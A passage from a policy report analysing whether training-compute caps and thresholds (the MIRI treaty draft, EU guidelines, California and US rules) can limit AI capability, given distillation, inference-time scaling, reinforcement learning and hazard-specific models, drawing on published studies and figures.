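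The 7B student is hard for a compute cap to cover, because its base model is within the MIRI limit and the distillation run is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would start. In DeepSeek's own tests, the student did far better than GPT-4o at contest mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on AIME, and about equally well on science, where GPT-4o scored 49.9 per cent on GPQA. GPT-4o may have taken around 50 times as much compute to train.

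DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32B base model, without a teacher. That version scored 47 per cent on AIME, well short of the distilled model's 72.6.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples, chosen from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in the examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, few enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI draft. The model had solved eight of 30 AIME problems before the training and solved 15 after it. Training on the whole pool gave no substantial further gain. Muennighoff and colleagues think the base model could already reason and the examples only taught it to use that ability. If so, most of the compute behind the result was the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP used in pretraining.

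Apple researchers led by Dan Busbridge tested more systematically when distillation saves compute in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation can produce a better student than ordinary pretraining for the same student compute if the teacher already exists or will train many students, though only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Ordinary pretraining is generally the better use of compute if a developer would have to train the teacher for just one student. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from not counting the compute that someone else has already used to train the teacher. The researchers also found that a small student can learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one.

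For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The reduction on particular tests can be much larger. In the R1 experiment it was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which is good reason to distrust any estimate based on one test. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from larger ones, do nearly as well as the larger models in head-to-head user votes but often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

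### How far open-weight models lag

The most recent estimate is that the best open-weight model trails the best proprietary one by three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index of many tests and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lags could be longer.

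Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capability index for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking skill in October.

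The leading open-weight models are large. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 lagged frontier models by six to 12 months. It warned that the lag might be longer in practice because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

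Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is a more recent example. It has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. It has an ECI score of 145, the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest flagship model when it came out less than seven months earlier. A developer could train a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 55 trillion tokens before reaching the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for the previous Qwen series, so a model of this kind could fit under the cap. If inspectors counted all 35 billion parameters, as Hooker recommends, the model would reach the cap at under 5 trillion tokens.

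### How much do Chinese laboratories owe to distillation?

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that got around regional restrictions. The agencies don't estimate how much distillation improved any model.

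The agencies also get the chronology wrong. They write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used those two models for later versions of V3, but only after the period the agencies give.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. The review is good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying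 engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, calls it "part of the reason" for China's progress.

The most specific figures come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, nearly all of them from MiniMax and Moonshot. He thinks that is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but doubts that it was crucial. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but on his assumptions it comes to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion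 that was enough for the R1 students. The content of the exchanges matters more than their number, and DeepSeek used some of them to grade answers and others to find politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions.

Sceptics have a better argument, based on how developers now train reasoning models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples only give a model its start and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. At that stage, according to the post, the model has to learn from its own attempts because another model's attempts make poor training material. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that even the start was optional, by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone. That version worked, though it was less efficient and its output was somewhat odd.

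This argument is weaker when the developer has access to the teacher model's full probabilities for each token. For its Qwen3 series, Alibaba had an 8-billion-parameter student generate its own answers, then trained it to match a larger model's probabilities at each token. The student scored 74.4 per cent on AIME after 1,800 hours of chip time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6 per cent. Chinese companies can't easily use this method with Claude or GPT, but anyone can use it with an open-weight teacher.

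Distillation seems to have helped Chinese laboratories substantially, but it is probably not the core of their work. Either way, it poses a problem for a training cap. If the American agencies are right, a Chinese model's own FLOP count omits much of the compute that made it capable. If the sceptics are right, Chinese developers came within months of the frontier largely through their own methods, with training runs of around 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only a very low cap would have stopped them.

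### Would capping teachers also limit students?

Supporters of a cap can reply that a student needs a teacher, so if nobody may train a stronger model, nobody can distill one. The R1 results fit this, because every student scored below its teacher on all three tests and the gap grew as the students got smaller. Epoch AI likewise treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up. The White House official Michael Kratsios argued in a memo, covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

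Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus. A developer can also have the teacher answer each question many times and train the student on only the best answers, which are better than the teacher's average. Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student further. The MIRI draft would limit this step by forbidding post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

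A cap also comes too late for teacher models that already exist. Governments could order companies to close off access to their proprietary models, but they couldn't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese open models, so both sides of any US-China agreement already have copies.

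Someone could distill one of these models on a cluster too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft. Ergo would barely fit in the memory of 16 H100s at one byte per parameter. Generating 4 billion tokens with it would take about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly eight days if the chips run at a tenth of their usual training speed, as they might when generating text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on those tokens would take another day and a half.

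The student would probably be weaker than Ergo, and its maker could have run Ergo on the same chips anyway. Distillation by itself mostly spreads existing abilities. That is a serious problem for a treaty meant to limit who has them, because a 32-billion-parameter model runs on far less hardware than a trillion-parameter one. It matters less for a treaty meant to prevent new abilities, unless the student becomes the starting point for further training.

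### Which compute to count

Whether a distilled model stays under a compute threshold depends partly on which compute the law counts. For the 7B model distilled from R1, the total under the broadest definition is more than 10,000 times the total under the narrowest.

| Compute included | Running total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the teacher's answers | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| Plus generating those answers | 4.6 × 10^20 |
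| Plus the student's earlier pretraining | 8 × 10^23 |
| Plus training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^24 |

Only the last total exceeds the MIRI cap, and the draft's definition of a training run doesn't cover all the compute in that total. California's count is about 8 × 10^23. Of the three, only the EU's guidelines include the teacher model's compute.

Under a separate rule in the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the 7B student, a third of the original compute is about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the answers and training on them took less than a five-hundredth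 of that. But if the teacher's compute counted towards the modification, the total would be five times the original model's training compute, and the modifier would become a provider.

Counting the teacher's compute makes sense, since some of the student's ability comes from it, but it is hard to do. A developer that distills GPT or Claude doesn't know how many FLOP went into the teacher, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the figure for each model. If the developer bought the answers from a reseller or found them in a public dataset, it may not even know which model wrote them. The web now contains so much AI-written reasoning that the Zyphra researcher doubts any developer can remove it all from its training data. If that is right, nearly every new model is trained partly on the output of unknown models.

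Counting a teacher's compute in full would also cover many harmless models. A company that trained a small customer-service model on 1,000 answers from a 10^26 FLOP teacher would have to report more than 10^26 FLOP. The student's own compute understates what went into its abilities, but adding all of the teacher's usually makes the total far too high. A fair count would include only part of the teacher's compute, and nobody has a method for working out how much.

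Enforcement is weaker than the definitions. Ansari finds that the EU, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary scheme rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold. Chips with built-in FLOP counters would solve only part of this problem, because even a perfect counter would record the 1.7 × 10^20 operations that trained the 7B student but not where its training text came from.

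## What does compute spent after training do to a training cap?

A training cap does not limit the compute people use to run a finished model, and many models solve harder problems when they run for longer. Researchers call this inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling. It weakens a cap if someone can run a permitted model long enough to get results that would otherwise need a model trained with more compute than the cap allows.

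### Reasoning longer and trying again

The simplest method is to let the model reason longer before it answers, so that it can work in steps and detect mistakes. Software can also collect many complete answers and choose one by majority vote or with a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Or it can score unfinished answers and continue only the promising ones, much as a chess program drops bad lines early. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these methods as interchangeable, because they need different amounts of compute and fail in different ways.

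Repeated attempts are powerful when there is a good checker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But somebody has to recognise the right answer among the 100. A majority vote would probably select the model's most common mistake instead.

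Agents use both approaches. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A developer can let one agent work for millions of tokens or run many agents on the same task in parallel.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a third of what training on that token would take. If a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10 million tokens on a task, the total is

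2 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^7) = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

Five million such tasks use as much compute as a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and 500,000 use as much as a run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. If an H100 generates text at a tenth of its usual training speed, each task takes about 14 chip-hours. The estimate is rough for agents because they reread much of the same text at every step. Software can save and reuse some of the results, but very long passages need extra arithmetic that the formula leaves out.

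### How much training can inference replace?

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the standard early estimate in 2023. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces, is that a developer can train with a tenth of the compute if it uses somewhat more than ten times as much for inference. They thought repeated attempts could make up for a cut of up to a thousandfold in training compute when answers are easy to check, though this would take a million times as much inference compute. When answers are hard to check, they put the limit at a tenfold cut, for about 28 times as much inference compute.

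Epoch AI concludes that a developer who is free to choose should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. In its example, a company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and give its customers the same performance with about a fifth of the total compute. A training cap below 10 units would prevent this, so the company would keep using about five times as much compute as it needed to. The extra compute would be a heavy burden for a service with millions of users but would hardly matter to someone using the model for one important task.

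Charlie Snell and co-authors tested the exchange on mathematics questions in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They compared a model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, and gave each the same total compute for training and use. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both train on the same text, the smaller one can use

M + 3 × (D_train / D_use) × (M − 1)

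times its normal inference compute. D_train is the number of pretraining tokens, and D_use is the number of tokens the model generates in use. For M = 14, the multiple is about 258 if the model generates 0.16 tokens for every pretraining token, but only 16 if it generates 22.

With light use, the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions or under heavy use. Someone seeking a dangerous result may need only a few answers, and a training cap works less well under such light use. But Snell and co-authors also found that none of their methods helped much on hard problems.

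Later results on mathematics were more striking. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of competition problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The small models relied on a second model trained to judge their reasoning, and the best way to use the extra compute depended on the judge and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model the best result from any method kept improving as the compute budget grew.

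In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written as part of a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used public test results to estimate how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,000 tokens over the whole test, and models trained with 10^24 used 1.6 million. He estimated that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Smaller models also use fewer FLOP per token, which would make the increase in inference compute smaller still. Most of the training figures are outsiders' estimates, so the result supports the 2023 rule of thumb but doesn't make it much more precise.

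He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On a difficult scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. If that pattern is general, then on hard tasks, where a capped model would most need extra inference, inference is a poor substitute for training.

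These comparisons all take existing models as given, whereas a developer under a cap would build a model that was good at using inference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out what such a model should look like. They looked for the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k that give the best results when

6 × N × D ≤ training budget and 2 × N × k ≤ inference budget per token

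A smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the compute that Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, needs for one. The best choice was therefore a much smaller model than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, trained on far more text. Roberts and colleagues checked this by heavily overtraining some models, which beat the conventional ones. But every model they tested had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so their forecasts for runs as large as 10^25 FLOP are a long extrapolation. If the forecasts are even roughly right, exchange rates measured on today's models understate what a developer could get from a capped training run.

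### Where the gains level off

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most careful measurements of what compute spent after training adds. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget on five tests.

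| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

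HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau, since using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The small gains in programming are harder to interpret because evaluators already allow large budgets for programming tasks, and the increases were less than twofold. On FrontierMath, the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain, and the test used only 12 problems.

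On some tests, resubmitting answers helped much more when the model got automated feedback on whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and only 9 without it. Splitting the tokens among several parallel attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks in which an agent gradually changes files or a computer system.

Extra tokens help models a great deal with hacking, perhaps because an agent can test whether an exploit works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on short hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled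 every 4.7 months at the lower budget, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about 13 months of progress. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI cap.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, found no plateau in performance on such attacks as token budgets grew. In later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models levelled off. The oldest stalled early, and the newest levelled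 off after completing most of the attack.

AISI also finds that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, especially on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla finds no consistent change in the rate of gain on question-and-answer tests, but scores generally came to peak at larger budgets. Under a fixed training cap, better methods could therefore make models more useful per token and let them use more tokens before they stop improving.

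### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also comes after pretraining, but it changes the model's parameters, so it is training. A law that counts all training compute includes it, but a cap on pretraining alone would miss it. So would a limit on pretraining loss, which barely changed between GPT-4o and o3.

Reinforcement learning took comparatively little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on it for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without a teacher's examples, or 3.75 per cent of the time spent on pretraining. The paper puts the increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. By mid-2025, xAI was reportedly using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, according to *Inference Scaling and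 AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Counting only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would leave out about half of that model's training compute.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains for the money. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports that it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, raising its score on a software-engineering test from 58.4 to 72.6. Spending $0.9 million on the smaller model raised its score from 48.7 to 65.7, well above the larger model's starting score. For the larger model, generating attempts and updating the parameters each accounted for a little under 44 per cent of the cost, and grading the attempts accounted for the rest.

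Xiaomi's larger run would probably exceed the MIRI draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. If a chip-hour cost $2 and the chips generated and graded text at a tenth of their training speed, $2.6 million would pay for about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The price and speeds are assumptions, but the run would be within the limit only if this estimate were at least nine times too high. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero would have been slightly above or below the limit.

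Returns to reinforcement learning eventually diminish. Khatri and colleagues fit the share of problems a model solves, R, to the compute used, C:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the share of problems the model solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, three times C_mid brings 75 per cent of the possible gain and ten times C_mid brings 91 per cent. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run predicted the later part. Some changes in method raise the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A limit on FLOP would not prevent gains of that kind, and a developer already near the ceiling would lose little by stopping training.

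Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which is an argument for a cap. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed compute budget between the two stages. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5 per cent at small budgets and 32 per cent at large ones, because reinforcement learning worked poorly when the model had learned little in pretraining. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so the percentages may not apply to them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still let developers start from much stronger models than this one.

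### Gains for one use, and gains for the next model

Critics saw the problem for compute thresholds soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter post from that autumn, argued that California's SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1's early versions. Toby Ord made the argument most fully, first in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and then in his longer report. He distinguishes compute used to improve answers for users from compute a developer uses to improve its next model.

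A user who spends compute on an answer has to spend it again on every new task. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. This fits his estimate that ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the pretraining. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the longer one takes 10 million, or about 2 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. A thousand such answers would use 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the forbidden 10^27 FLOP training run would use 500,000 times as much.

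The same costs would slow the spread of powerful AI. If a model needs 100 times as much compute for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stealing the model's parameters also becomes less worthwhile, since the thief still has to pay for the chips to run it. Ord notes that this offers little protection against someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as making a chemical or biological weapon, because they could use 100,000 times the normal compute on those tasks.

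How far compute spent after training can make up for less training compute depends on where the gains level off. Ord accepts that current techniques often stop helping after a few orders of magnitude, though companies keep extending the range. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every half-year he examined, and takes this as some evidence that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can't be raised to the level of one trained with 10^27. But he did not study repeated attempts with a checker, which had by far the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

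Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be among the largest. This is a good argument for a reporting trigger, which has to pick out the most capable models, but a weaker one for a cap, which has to keep every permitted model below some absolute level of danger. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though he admits that this would make the rule less clear.

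Compute used to improve the next model has a more lasting effect. A developer can run a model for a long time, keep its best work and train a new model to produce work of that quality directly. Repeating this cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A network proposed moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to look further ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, which is roughly professional strength. It had therefore learned much of what the search discovered.

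The rules of Go determine who has won, but most questions have no such clear test of an answer. Ord thinks the method may work for language models only in fields like mathematics and programming, or may stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla considers the method the more serious threat to a cap. He argues that the trend towards small models that are cheap to run suits it, but public data cannot show whether any company is running the full cycle.

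A training cap would miss much of the compute used to generate a model's outputs and train on the best of them. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. That takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the best attempt at each problem takes another 6 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. As with distillation, the draft's definition leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts, whereas the EU would count both.

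Outsiders might not learn of the result for some time. Ord believes that duties under the EU AI Act begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. But Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

Ansari considers inference the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least. Ord points out that the code of practice accompanying the EU's threshold does require developers to consider inference compute once a model is above it. That requirement would never apply to a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous only with heavy use.

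### Would chip counts, costs or speed limits help?

Heavy inference needs many chips, and a treaty can count them. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves outside monitored facilities could complete about 28 tasks of ten million tokens each per day, if they ran at a tenth of their training speed. A government with 100,000 chips could complete about 170,000 such tasks a day. Counting chips therefore limits how much work a state can get out of a capped model, and is the best available answer to the objection for states. It does little to limit an individual, who may need only a few of those 28 tasks.

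Even for states, counting chips is not enough, because a government could register every chip and still use them all for one military project. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were running. The same number of chips can also do more each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Ord adds that inference can be spread over many sites, whereas training works best in one large data centre. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by covering small clusters, but inspectors would have many more places to search.

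Cost restrains only individuals and small groups, since a state can pay, and it restrains even them less than one might expect. AISI and the security company Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of that work, puts the average cost of an AISI run with a 50-million-token budget at about $10 and the maximum at $60. At the average price, a billion tokens would cost about $200. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one standard set of tests has also dropped by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a weighted average excluding an outlier. Cost would still deter a small group from work that needs many thousands of long runs.

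Some proposals would also limit how fast a system can run. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* pairs a training cap of 10^27 FLOP with a running limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, a model with 100 billion active parameters could process 500 million tokens a second, enough to finish 50 ten-million-token tasks every second. The limit would constrain an enormous system but not someone using a small model intensively. President Biden's order also used 10^20 operations per second, but only to determine which computing clusters companies had to report, as Ansari explains in his study of hardware controls. A much lower speed limit would need a strict definition of a "system", because a state could otherwise run a thousand copies side by side, each within the limit.

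Enforcing any speed limit against a state would also require technology that does not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In *Beyond Training* he reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference, 15 of which build on technology that commercial providers already use. He rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Providers can already slow down or cut off a customer, but they can't do this to someone running an open-weight model on their own chips.

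For now, therefore, speed limits work only against individuals who use commercial services. To restrain a state, inspectors would need access to its data centres and reliable records of what runs there. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such records for AI companies, covering all the compute they use, including inference.

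## Do particular hazards follow general ability?

Better methods, distillation and inference all change how much ability people can get from a given amount of training compute. A law based on compute also assumes that more capable models are more dangerous, which is truer for some hazards than others. Compute is a poor guide to which biological design tools are dangerous or which leading chatbot is most persuasive. It is a better guide to hacking skill, and probably better still to how likely an AI is to escape human control, which is what the treaty drafters worry about most.

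### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The broadest evidence for using training compute as a proxy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need to know. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that models' knowledge in all three fields, as measured by this test, rises strongly with both general ability and training compute.

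Some of that correlation may reflect skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. More capable models may be better at noticing such patterns. *FUSE* (2026), a test of chemical and biological knowledge with 3,773 questions, also concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates what models know about actual hazards. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 16.8 points lower on a more specific subset than on the whole set. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, scored 14.8 points lower, so the gap doesn't seem to close reliably as models improve.

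The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that even a fair written test may not predict what someone could do in a laboratory with a model's help. So although compute seems to explain much of the variation in what models know about hazards, at least over a wide range of model sizes, it is much less certain how much it explains their practical usefulness to an attacker.

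### Biological and chemical design tools

The clearest exceptions are models built for one scientific job. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had tested their own model for possible misuse. In under six hours on an in-house server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, and a list of candidates is far from being a weapon. But even a modern H100 chip performs fewer than 10^19 FLOP in six hours, so this kind of work falls far below every compute threshold now in law or in a treaty draft.

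Tools that predict or design biological molecules also need little compute. Heim and Koessler cite a figure of roughly a hundredth of what general-purpose models need, so a threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many developers. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took around 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. It is not a weapon, but it is a useful biological tool that falls below the level at which even the MIRI draft, the strictest proposal, starts monitoring. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calls compute controls impractical for most such tools, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

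Heim and Koessler distinguish these tools from larger models that learn from biological sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. One example is ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale reported training with just over 10^24 FLOP. That would put it slightly above the MIRI cap unless officials exempted it as medical technology.

President Biden's order contains no explanation for its separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. The most likely reason is that such models become useful with much less compute than chatbots do. But if they need a hundredth as much, the equivalent of the general threshold of 10^26 would be 10^24, ten times the figure in the order. The drafters may have thought biological ability more dangerous or just wanted a safety margin.

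Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold for biological models makes sense. It would require a strong relationship between compute and risk within biology, and they offer only initial thoughts on whether one exists. The definition of a biological model is also easy to get around, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, because a developer can change the share of biological data in the training set. A specialised tool's intended purpose probably matters far more than its training compute.

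### General models as advisers

Chatbots pose a different biological hazard because they can advise people who lack scientific training. Training compute is a better proxy for this hazard, since general models' scientific advice has improved along with their overall ability. AISI reports that they now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols.

Compute separates recent models less well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on biological troubleshooting and practical know-how. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip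 speed used earlier. The company has not published a figure for the closed model, but Epoch AI estimates that even the older GPT-4o took more than ten times as much compute.

That near-tie may exaggerate how similar the models are. The best of them scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts, so the test may have had little room to show differences between them. OpenAI may also have used stronger models to help train the open one. Either way, a compute cap set between the two would have separated models that scored almost the same on this test.

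AI developers have trouble deciding when a model's advice becomes dangerous. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met that standard. Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons, is also hard to apply. The company acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already give "significant help" if the phrase is read literally, so it evidently uses a narrower reading. If developers can't settle the question with access to the finished model, a regulator can't settle it from a FLOP count alone.

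### Changing the data at equal compute

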